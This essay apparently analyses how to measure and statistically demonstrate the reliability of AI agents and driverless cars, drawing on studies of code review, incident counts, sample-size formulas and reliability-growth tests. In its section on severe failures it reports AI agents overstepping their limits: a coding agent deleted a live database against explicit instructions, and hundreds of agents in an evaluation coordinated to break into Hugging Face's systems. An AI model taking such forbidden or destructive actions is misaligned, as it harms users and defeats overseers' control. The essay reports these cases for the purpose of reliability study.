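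Users may keep the overall success rate steady without meaning to. A manager might give an agent only the jobs she expects it to complete at least 80% of the time. When a better model arrives, it succeeds more often on those jobs, so she adds harder ones until the hardest are again near 80%. Her recorded success rate would stay about the same year after year because it depends on how much failure she tolerates. The improvement would appear in the amount and difficulty of the work she gives the agent.

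The mix can also shift toward easier tasks if a product attracts many new users with simple requests, and its success rate then rises even if the agent hasn't changed. Dividing tasks by difficulty, as OpenAI did, helps only if the divisions are narrow enough. If researchers moved from mostly four-hour tasks to mostly eight-hour ones, the success rate for a class of four-to-eight-hour tasks could stall even as the agent improved.

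Comparisons between agents have the same problem. Programmers submit changes to a shared program as pull requests, which other people can review before merging them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from OpenAI's Codex were merged significantly faster than those from other agents, and suggested that developers may use Codex for simpler, better-defined tasks. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that whether one was merged depended most on attributes of the submitter, both for people's own work and for agents'. A rising merge rate could therefore mean that developers with more experience had started using agents.

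### How human correction hides failures

When a person fixes an agent's mistake before anyone else sees it, the failure goes unrecorded. The reliability of the finished work depends on both the agent and the person checking it, so it can stay the same while the agent improves if the checking gets worse.

This may have happened at a software company studied from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The company's 802 developers had nearly reached that goal ten months later, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The share of pull requests that were merged hardly changed, and the share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly.

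Those flat rates may not be good news about AI-written code, because code review had also changed. The number of pull requests had roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, which at three times the volume means about nine times as many changes without human review. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review made up for much of this decline, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

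A revert is the end of a chain of events. Someone submits a defective change, reviewers miss it, and later somebody notices the defect and undoes the change. The next table shows how the same revert rate can result from quite different situations:

| | Changes with a defect | Defects caught in review | Defective changes that reach users | Of those, noticed and reverted | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
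| At the start | 10% | 60% | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Better agents, weaker review | 8% | 50% | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Same agents, weaker review, less noticing | 10% | 50% | 5% | 40% | 2% |

The agents have improved in the second row but not in the third, where users are worse off. Someone who saw only the last column couldn't distinguish these situations from each other or from one in which nothing had changed.

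He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes went through no more rounds of review than other changes of similar size by the same developers in the same month. Over the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This second test would miss defects that someone else fixed or that took more than two weeks to appear. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their former number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The company's data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old defects that nobody previously had time for or new ones that AI had introduced.

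AI-written pull requests were about six percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. This doesn't show that people undo AI-written changes less often.

He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. If AI-written code had been much worse than people's, reverts should have climbed as the company let it grow to 90% of all changes and reviewed less of it. A gradual rise or fall in defects could still have gone unnoticed. The company also had unusually favourable conditions, with unlimited AI tools and many new programs to work on.

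Reviewers elsewhere are also examining code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. From early 2024 to June 2026, people consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with AI use. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI pull requests and to 46% for the others.

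*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in the open-source projects it examined were closed without explicit review. When AI was involved, developers who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster and with less scrutiny than the project's core members. With so little review, acceptance is weak evidence that the work was correct.

The problem extends beyond programming. If a customer-service company counts a conversation as resolved whenever the customer leaves without asking to speak to a person, its resolution rate includes customers who gave up. The rate would rise whether the agent became better at solving problems or at discouraging complaints.

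### Severe failures and missing exposure

Average success rates measure rare, severe failures poorly, and these failures have mostly become known one at a time. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI model host. Like the Cruise collision, this single event had large consequences even though it would barely change an average. OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models intended for release and tightened the restrictions on its research systems.

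The number of such incidents per year can rise while the failure rate falls if agents are used more, as can happen with a growing fleet of driverless cars. The yearly count alone therefore doesn't show whether agents have become more reliable.

Agent use has grown fast enough that incident counts could rise without agents becoming less reliable. At OpenAI, the total running time of research agents was below the researchers' own working time before June 2026, but by mid-August it was 3.1 times as long as theirs. Unless the number of researchers changed a lot, the agents' hours had more than tripled within a few months, so three times as many incidents would have been consistent with a constant rate per hour. Outside OpenAI, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, according to a later Anthropic study of Claude Code.

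The number of failures can be as uncertain as the exposure. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, after exchanging tens of thousands of messages and files. This could be counted as one incident or as about 700 failed runs, but the runs were not independent because the agents influenced one another. The agents were also working in a test of hacking skills, so dividing either count by the number of tasks that agents do for ordinary customers would give a meaningless rate.

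Outsiders hear only of incidents that someone discovers and discloses. A deleted database is hard to miss, but an agent that copies a confidential file to the wrong place may leave no obvious trace. If companies improve their monitoring or regulators start to require reports, the number of reported incidents will rise even if agents behave no worse. Press coverage can also raise the number, because reporters are more likely to take interest in a customer whose agent destroyed his data when similar stories are already in the news.

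The most useful measure of exposure to a failure is the number of times it could have happened. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a million tool calls would include about 8,000 irreversible ones. If an agent got one in 1,000 of those wrong, it would make eight irreversible mistakes per million calls. Its owner could halve that number by requiring approval for half of the irreversible actions, provided the approvers caught every mistake, but this would not make the agent itself less error-prone.

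The same reasoning applies to teams that give their agents read-only access. An agent that can't write to a live database can't delete it, however unreliable the agent is, so its clean record isn't evidence that it would be safe with wider access.

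## How much evidence shows that failures are rare?

An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of getting through a 100-task test without a failure, so a perfect score on such a test doesn't show that an agent is 99.9% reliable. Testers need more evidence when failures are rarer, and they usually need more to show that a failure rate has fallen than to show that it is low.

### The rule of three

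Suppose an agent has the same probability *f* of failing on every task, and its failures are independent. It completes *n* tasks without a failure with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is almost exactly −*f*, so

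*f* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A clean record over 300 tasks puts the bound at 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% or 0.01% takes 3,000 or 30,000 tasks. If the agent fails once, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and if it fails twice, 6.3. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 4,700 tasks with one failure and 6,300 with two.

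An agent's true failure rate has to be much lower than the claimed rate for the agent to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 0.05%, the agent has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

The rule also assumes that the tester chose the number of tasks in advance. Suppose a developer responds to every failure with a repair that does nothing and restarts the count. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% would complete 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure after about 19,000 tasks on average, and the developer could present those 3,000 as proof that the repairs had worked.

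### Hundreds of millions of miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Other questions take more miles:

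| What the miles should show | For deaths | For reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The fleet's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

In the last row, the fleet has an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which statisticians call 80% power. If the fleet's death rate were only 5% lower than the human one, the fleet would need 215 billion miles.

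Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. At the time, Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles in about six years. Waymo, the successor to that project, now drives three times that distance every week and had reached 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. It covered those miles by carrying passengers, so it gathered most of this evidence after release.

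That total is almost the 275 million miles required in the first row, but those miles must include no deaths. Waymo reports three crashes in its most severe category, which combines serious injuries and deaths. If those crashes caused one death, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. The miles also come from many versions of the software and only from city streets, while the human figure covers all roads.

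The billions of miles in the table are what it takes to detect small differences. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, it would have an 87% chance of causing at most two deaths over about 580 million miles, which is few enough to show that its rate is lower. At four million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance about a year and a half after June 2026.

### Where testing runs out

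Aircraft controls need much lower failure rates than cars do. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

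Extrapolating from past repairs doesn't remove the need to wait for rare failures. Butler and Finelli used data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. In their analysis, if a system has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore only 50%, and we can be 99.9% confident of just one more hour.

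Such evidence also built up slowly in their test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6, while the total test time grew by a factor of almost 12. That is close to the factor of about 13 expected under the long-tail model with *a* = 2.

Language-model agents are easier to test in large numbers than flight systems. Butler and Finelli assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a flight system, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. It can therefore complete 3,000 runs in a day, but it still needs realistic tasks that differ from one another and a reliable way to grade the results.

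The evidence also goes out of date quickly, because a changed agent needs new tests. If an agent does 10,000 tasks a month and its owner replaces the model every month, no version's own record can bring the upper bound on its failure rate below 0.03%, even if it never fails.

### What it takes to detect an improvement

To find out whether a new version fails less often, a tester has to measure both versions. If their true failure rates are *f*₁ and *f*₂, the number of independent runs needed for each is about

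*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)] / (*f*₁ − *f*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives 80% power.

| Improvement | Runs per version, starting from 10% | Starting from 1% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate falls by a fifth | 3,200 | 35,000 | 350,000 |
| Failure rate halves | 430 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
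| Failure rate falls by a nine | 100 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

Telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes 4,700 runs of each version, and telling 0.1% from 0.05% takes ten times as many. The expected number of failures is nearly the same in both cases, at about 47 from the old version and 23 from the new one.

Developers who frequently release small improvements can detect progress with fewer runs by comparing versions that are further apart. If each monthly release cuts the failure rate by a fifth, starting from 1%, detecting the first improvement takes 35,000 runs of each version. After twelve releases the rate has fallen by 93%, and about 1,000 runs each of the original version and the twelfth release would be enough to detect the drop.

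Choosing between theories of failure also takes many tasks when failures are rare. At failure rates around 0.01%, telling apart the two hazard curves that Hamilton fitted to METR's results would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally unrelated ones. METR's newer suite has 228 tasks.

### Why repeated runs count for less

All these numbers apply to independent runs, but runs of the same task tend to have the same result. The within-task correlation, which measures this tendency, is 0 if two runs of one task agree no more often than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always agree. With *m* runs per task and a correlation of *r*, dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* gives the equivalent number of independent runs.

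Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their 26 airline tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs per agent. If the correlation is 0.7, the divisor is 3.8, so the 130 runs contain about as much information as 34 independent ones. Running each task 1,000 times would raise that number only to about 37.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain this by splitting the variance of an average success rate into two parts. For *M* tasks with *N* runs each, it is

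*v*/*M* + *q*/(*N* × *M*)

where *v* is the variance of the true success probability from task to task, and *q* is the average variance between runs of one task. More runs reduce only the second part, while more tasks reduce both. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave 0.025, about a third of the correct value. In their example, even unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would leave a standard error of about 0.07.

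The first part matters only for conclusions about other tasks. An owner who cares only about those 20 tasks can make the estimate as precise as desired by adding runs. This difference is especially important for rare failures. If an agent completes 100 runs of each of 30 tasks without a failure, those 3,000 runs show that it very rarely fails on those tasks. But there may be other tasks on which it always fails, and testing 30 tasks gives only 30 chances to find one. By the rule of three, such tasks could still make up 10% of the agent's work.

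Testing two versions on the same tasks reduces the problem, because a hard task is usually hard for both. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on 98 retail tasks from Thinkingbox. Its success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, and each figure had a standard error of about four percentage points. If the two versions had been tested on separate samples of tasks, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. But the trained model did better on 45 of the shared tasks and worse on 16. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 times.

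Milletarì and Kundu give a standard error of 0.8 points for the gap, which is too small for conclusions about retail tasks in general. It accounts only for variation between runs and leaves out how much the gap differs from task to task.

### Testing the rare cases more often

Testers can get by with far less exposure if they skip the uneventful part. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car once per million miles, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of those cases. That is one collision per 100 million miles, so observing 100 collisions on the road would take ten billion miles. A simulator can stage 10,000 such encounters and produce about 100 collisions. The tester then recovers the true rate by multiplying the 1% by the natural frequency of one encounter per million miles, a correction called reweighting.

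In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) built the University of Michigan's virtual traffic by removing moments that didn't affect safety from the training data. They report that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient.

The result depends on how often pedestrians step out in real traffic. If the calculation uses a rate of once per million miles but the true rate is three times per million, the estimated collision rate is a third of the true one, however many encounters the simulator runs. The virtual pedestrians must also move like real ones.

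*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a similar method for language models. The tester steers a model to give harmful answers more often, then uses importance sampling, which reweights the results, to estimate how likely those answers are without steering. This helps when harmful answers to a given request are rare, but the tester still has to supply the request.

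### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Testers can also learn something about failures before any occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a particular harmful answer, even when the model usually refused. They then used the ten requests with the highest probabilities to forecast how likely the worst request in a much larger set would be to produce that answer.

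The forecasting method assumes that the logarithm of the highest failure probability among a set of requests shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 requests and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly see no failures.

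Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. In a broader set of comparisons, 72% were. The remaining forecasts could be far off, since the typical error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

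The test requests must come from the same mix as those in real use, and the method needs a probability for each one. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate this probability directly from the model because they were looking for a specific piece of text. For an agent that takes hundreds of steps, a tester would generally have to repeat each task many times to estimate it.

### Near misses and stress tests

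Near misses, such as hard braking or a destructive command that a person blocks just in time, also provide evidence before a serious failure occurs. If one near miss in 50 becomes a crash, near misses are 50 times as common as crashes, and a tester can detect a halving of the rate with about a fiftieth of the driving. This works only if the ratio stays the same. An update that makes a car brake more gently could halve hard stops without preventing any crashes. Some severe failures also have few recognisable near misses, as when the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after a collision.

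Engineers often test physical products under more stress than they will meet in use, because a bridge that holds twice its normal load will also hold the normal one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this reasoning transfers poorly to software, which fails because of particular combinations of events rather than excessive load. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues suggest stresses such as altered requests and deliberately inserted errors. These can uncover faults, but stress tests alone can't be used to determine how often an agent fails on ordinary requests. An agent that fails on 20% of the stressed requests might fail on 2% of ordinary ones or on 0.02%.

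### Counting earlier evidence

A Bayesian analysis combines test results with the tester's earlier beliefs, called the prior. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, the prior counts as *b* extra tasks without a failure. After *n* test tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(*b* + *n*). If an owner's earlier evidence counts as 2,000 failure-free tasks, the owner needs only 1,000 more, instead of 3,000, to show a failure rate below 0.1%.

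How much testing a prior can replace depends on how good the reasons for it are. The previous version's record is a natural source, but it gives little evidence about any new failures the new version brings. A developer's general record is also weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all *n* of a developer's earlier products met their target, someone who started with no opinion should give the next one a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore justify 92% confidence, and reaching 99.9% would take about 1,000 successful products.

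Confidence in a very low failure rate has to come almost entirely from the prior, which is what someone believed before testing. For example, someone who can test a system for only 1,000 hours, but wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, must almost believe that before the test begins.

### Failures nobody has thought of

Reweighting assigns a failure rate of zero to any situation missing from the simulator, and the calculated margin of error does not reflect the omission. Extrapolation has a similar weakness, because the worst cases in the test may have nothing in common with a new kind of request that appears only after release. Near misses help only if someone recognises them, and a prior from an older version leaves out whatever is new.

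Suppose simulations show that known dangerous situations would cause one crash per 100 million miles, and the fleet has driven 30 million ordinary miles without meeting a dangerous situation that was missing from the simulator. By the rule of three, such situations could still occur as often as once every 10 million miles. If the car crashed in every one, they would cause ten times as many crashes as the known situations. More ordinary driving without meeting one would lower that bound, but more simulation of known situations wouldn't.

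An owner can also avoid depending on a failure rate that nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which a safety assessment may never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection must get it from a separate safety system.

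## Which measurements would tell a plateau from slow improvement?

A plateau and slow improvement produce nearly the same failure rates at first, so when to test matters as much as which test to use. For example, suppose an agent's first version (*t* = 0) fails on 8% of tasks. If the agent improves slowly, version *t* might fail on 8% × 2^(−*t*/2) of tasks, so the failure rate halves every two versions. If it is heading for a plateau, version *t* might fail on 2% + 6% × 0.6^*t* of tasks, so the failure rate approaches 2%.

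| Version | Slow improvement | Plateau | Independent runs needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 8.0% | No number is enough |
| 1 | 5.7% | 5.6% | 1.3 million |
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 119,000 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2,800 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 2.5% | 1,200 |
| 6 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 630 |

The last column is for a tester who measures one version and compares the result with both predictions. If slow improvement predicts a failure rate of *s* and the plateau predicts *p*, the number of runs is about

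*n* = [1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − *s*)²

The test again allows a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting slow improvement and has 80% power. Waiting from version 2 to version 6 cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of about 190.

The wait is longer if rare situations are slowing the improvement. The curve 8% × (1 + *t*/2.4)^(−1.08) behaves like a power law and keeps falling towards zero. At versions 2, 3 and 4 it gives 4.2%, 3.3% and 2.8%, the same as the plateau curve to one decimal place. At version 6 it gives 2.1% and the plateau curve gives 2.3%, and telling them apart takes about 36,000 runs. By version 10 the rates are 1.4% and 2.0%, and 2,600 runs are enough. A tester who considered only the faster of the two slow curves would therefore mistake the progress of an agent on this curve for a plateau.

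### Curves that agree about the past

METR's time horizons show the same problem in real data. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) fitted this data with a model that examiners use to score exams. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. Moss tried four shapes for how ability changes with release date: a straight line (exponential growth in the time horizon), a quadratic curve, a power law, and an S-curve that saturates. In this model, once a line of agents stops gaining ability, its failure rate on any given task stops falling, so saturation is a plateau.

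All four fitted about equally well. On a score for predicting results left out of the fit, they differed by at most about six points. Their forecasts for a one-month horizon at 50% success were very different:

| Shape of the ability curve | Forecast date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 |
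| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 |
| Saturating | Almost never | – |

A METR researcher replied that the organisation has data going back to 2019, and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period best. Moss added the older models and found that the scores differed by only about three points. His power-law curve could bend either way, and it gave no support to growth slower than exponential. This is some evidence against a gradual slowdown so far, but it doesn't rule out an S-curve that bends later.

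If agents still have no one-month horizon by June 2029, that result will fall outside the 95% intervals of the forecasts from all three growing curves. Moss warns that the intervals are too narrow, because he treated the human time for each task as known. A statistician who works with METR added that people had been timed on only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. The present task suite also can't measure horizons anywhere near a month, so METR or someone else would need much longer tasks before that date to check the forecasts.

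### Is the failure rate still falling?

Engineers have tests for whether a machine's failures are becoming less frequent, and these need only the time or exposure at which each failure happened. The Laplace test compares the average failure time with the middle of the record. If *n* failures occur over a total exposure *T*, and their average time is *m*, then

*U* = (*m* − *T*/2) / (*T*/√(12*n*))

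*U* is close to zero when the failure rate is constant, because the failures spread evenly, and negative when the rate is falling, because they bunch near the start. Even with a constant rate, *U* falls below −1.64 about 5% of the time by chance.

*Duane plots*, part of a reliability handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a prototype that engineers repaired during testing. It failed ten times in 1,500 hours, at 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478 hours. These times average 568 hours, so *U* is −1.33. A constant failure rate would produce a value that low or lower about 9% of the time.

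The handbook applies two other tests to the same ten failures. One counts how often a later gap between failures is longer than an earlier one. This happens in 33 of the 45 pairs, which is just enough for significance at the 5% level. The other, the Military Handbook test, adds up 2 × ln(*T*/*T*ᵢ) over all the failure times *T*ᵢ. If the failure rate were constant, a sum at least this large would occur 1.1% of the time. An analyst could therefore report strong evidence of improvement or hardly any, depending on which of the three tests they used, which is a good reason to choose the test before seeing the data.

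The choice of period matters even more when testing for a plateau. An agent that improved quickly and then stopped has most of its failures early on, so a trend test on its whole record will show improvement long after the improvement has ended. The test has to cover only the recent part of the record. The Laplace test needs about 160 failures in that period to have an 80% chance of detecting a failure rate that halves steadily over it. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, that takes about 22,000 tasks. A shorter record with no significant trend is therefore weak evidence of a plateau.

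Trend tests also assume that failures are independent, which can make a trend look more certain than it is. Pan and colleagues estimated the monthly change in disengagements per mile from 479 disengagements that four driverless-car companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate fell by about 2% a month, which was almost statistically significant if the events were independent. But its monthly counts varied twice as much as independent events would, perhaps because of changes in routes or in the fleet. After correcting for this, the 95% interval ran from a 5% fall each month to a 1% rise, which over two years means anything from a 70% fall to a rise of more than a quarter. Cruise's rate fell by 7% a month, and that decline remained statistically significant after the same correction.

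When failures come in clusters, such as after an outage, a tester can count each cluster once or widen the margin of error as Pan and colleagues did. If the variance doubles, the test needs about twice as many failures. A service that covers several cities or customers has a different problem, since each may have its own normal failure rate. Lindqvist's *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis* (2014) gives a version of the Military Handbook test for this case. It calculates the sum for each city or customer separately and then adds the sums, so a city with a permanently high failure rate doesn't look like a trend.

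### Does twice the exposure still bring the same cut?

A trend test can detect improvement, but distinguishing a slow approach from a plateau also requires knowing whether the improvement is running out. Engineers often use the Crow-AMSAA model for this, which describes the total number of failures by exposure *T* as

*N*(*T*) = *cT*^*b*

The failure rate at *T* is then *cbT*^(*b* − 1), the formula in JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026). The rate is constant if *b* is 1 and falls as a power law if *b* is below 1. Each doubling of exposure multiplies it by 2^(*b* − 1). In the long-tail model described earlier, *b* equals 1/*a*, so an agent with *a* = 2 has a *b* of 0.5, and its failure rate falls by 29% with every doubling.

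The engineer J. T. Duane noticed this pattern in 1964. NIST reports that in nearly all reliability improvement tests, across many industries, *b* is between 0.4 and 0.7. Each doubling of test time then cuts the failure rate by 19% to 34%.

The usual estimate of *b* is *n* divided by the sum of ln(*T*/*T*ᵢ). For the prototype with ten failures, the estimate is 0.54, but the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.92. Measuring *b* to within 10% takes nearly 400 failures.

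If the failure rate is approaching a floor, no single value of *b* fits the whole record, and the value fitted to the most recent tasks moves towards 1. The next table adds a floor of 1% to the long-tail example in which the failure rate after *n* tasks is 0.69/√*n*. Without the floor, *b* would stay at 0.50 and each doubling of *n* would multiply the failure rate by 0.71.

| Tasks so far | Failure rate with no floor | Failure rate with a 1% floor | Current *b* with the floor | Effect of the next doubling with the floor |
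|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 3.2% | 0.59 | × 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 1.7% | 0.71 | × 0.88 |
| 100,000 | 0.22% | 1.2% | 0.85 | × 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 1.1% | 0.94 | × 0.98 |

To tell a factor of 0.88 from 0.71, a tester needs about 330 failures from the version of the agent before the doubling and another 330 from the version after it. At a failure rate of 1.7%, collecting the first 330 takes nearly 20,000 tasks, more than the agent has done in total, but the tester can save a copy of each version and run it separately. At 100,000 tasks the factors are further apart, so about 180 failures from each version are enough.

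In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, NASA engineer Harry Jones argues that failure rates normally reach a floor. He examined 14 failure records from military handbooks and a journal article. Four showed no improvement. In nine of the other ten, he found that the failure rate fell rapidly for a short period, typically about six failures, and then stayed constant. The final rates averaged 17% of the initial ones.

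His method can find a floor where none exists. He took the last average failure rate in each record as the floor, subtracted it from the earlier rates, and fitted a power law to the differences. But any record with a finite number of failures ends with an average rate above zero, even if the rate would have kept falling. The result also depends heavily on the floor he assumes. For the first five failures of one record, his exponent for the speed of improvement was 0.55 with no floor and 1.23 with a floor of 0.22 failures per unit of time. He chose 0.1965, which makes the exponent almost exactly 1, the value his theory predicts. By the fiftieth failure, the average rate had dropped to 0.135, well below the floor he chose.

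That record contains better evidence of a slowdown. From the first failure to the tenth, elapsed time grew 80-fold and failures tenfold, giving a *b* of about 0.52. From the tenth to the fiftieth, time grew 6.5-fold and failures fivefold, giving a *b* of 0.86. Ten failures give only a rough estimate of the earlier value, but *b* rose, as it would if the failure rate had a floor.

A *b* near 1 can also mean that nobody is fixing anything. The engineers' model in NIST's *NHPP power law* assumes that the failure rate stays at its last value once improvement work ends. Testers should therefore repeat the doubling calculation with effort in place of exposure, using a measure such as fixes, engineers' hours or training runs. In the long-tail example with *a* = 2, doubling the number of fixes halves the failure rate. If fixes still have this effect but the team is making fewer of them, the agent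 hasn't reached a limit. If the team makes as many fixes as before but each doubling lowers the failure rate by less, a limit is more likely, though fixes may also have become smaller or moved to problems that matter less.

The growth of *b* can also mislead in the other direction. A new model that halves the rate of every kind of failure causes a sudden break in the curve, and an estimate of *b* across the break combines data from two different agents. Moving to harder tasks raises *b* even when the agent is improving, so the calculation needs a constant mix of tasks.

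### Are the failures new?

A floor can come from the same failures happening again and again or from new types arriving as fast as developers remove old ones. Sorting failures into types separates these two cases. The simplest measure is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If *n* failures of one version include *f*₁ types that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next failure will be of a type not yet in the record is about

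*f*₁/*n*

Failure types seen only once were nearly missed, so their number indicates how many other types the record did miss. Suppose one version of an agent fails 200 times in 20,000 tasks. Sixty types of failure occur once, fifteen occur twice, and the rest occur more often. The chance that the next failure is of an unseen type is about 30%, with a 95% margin of error of eight percentage points. Unseen types therefore cause about three failures per 1,000 tasks.

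*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the method to fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on millions of randomly altered inputs. In one example, a fuzzer tested image software for 12 hours with 63.6 million inputs and no crash. Exactly 447 paths through the program had been triggered only once, so the chance that the next input would trigger a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours, that chance was below one in a million. A simpler measure, the time since the last discovery, was far less reliable and could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

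A new kind of crash needs an unseen path, so the chance of a new path is also an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that this bound is available even when no error has appeared. Someone testing an agent can apply the same idea by sorting all tasks, including successful ones, into kinds of situation. If 40 kinds each appear exactly once in 10,000 tasks, the next task has about a 0.4% chance of being of a kind the agent hasn't met. Even if the agent failed on every such task, those failures would add at most about 0.4 percentage points to its failure rate.

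Estimating the total number of types is much less reliable. Böhme used a common formula that adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number of types found, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of types seen exactly once and exactly twice. His figures imply an estimated total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24 hours. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, more than the second estimate. A claim that an agent's developers have found, say, 98% of its failure types therefore deserves little trust.

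Good-Turing also assumes that the frequencies stay the same. The fuzzer chose new inputs partly by what it had already found, and this once made a forecast much too low. After ten minutes, the forecast was that the fuzzer would reach 72% of the code by the fifteenth minute, but it reached 83%. Repairs cause a similar problem for agents, because a failure type that developers fix after its first appearance stays in the "seen once" group only because it was fixed. The estimate therefore needs a test of one unchanged version. It also needs fixed rules for grouping failures, since an engineer who splits them finely enough can make every failure count as a new type.

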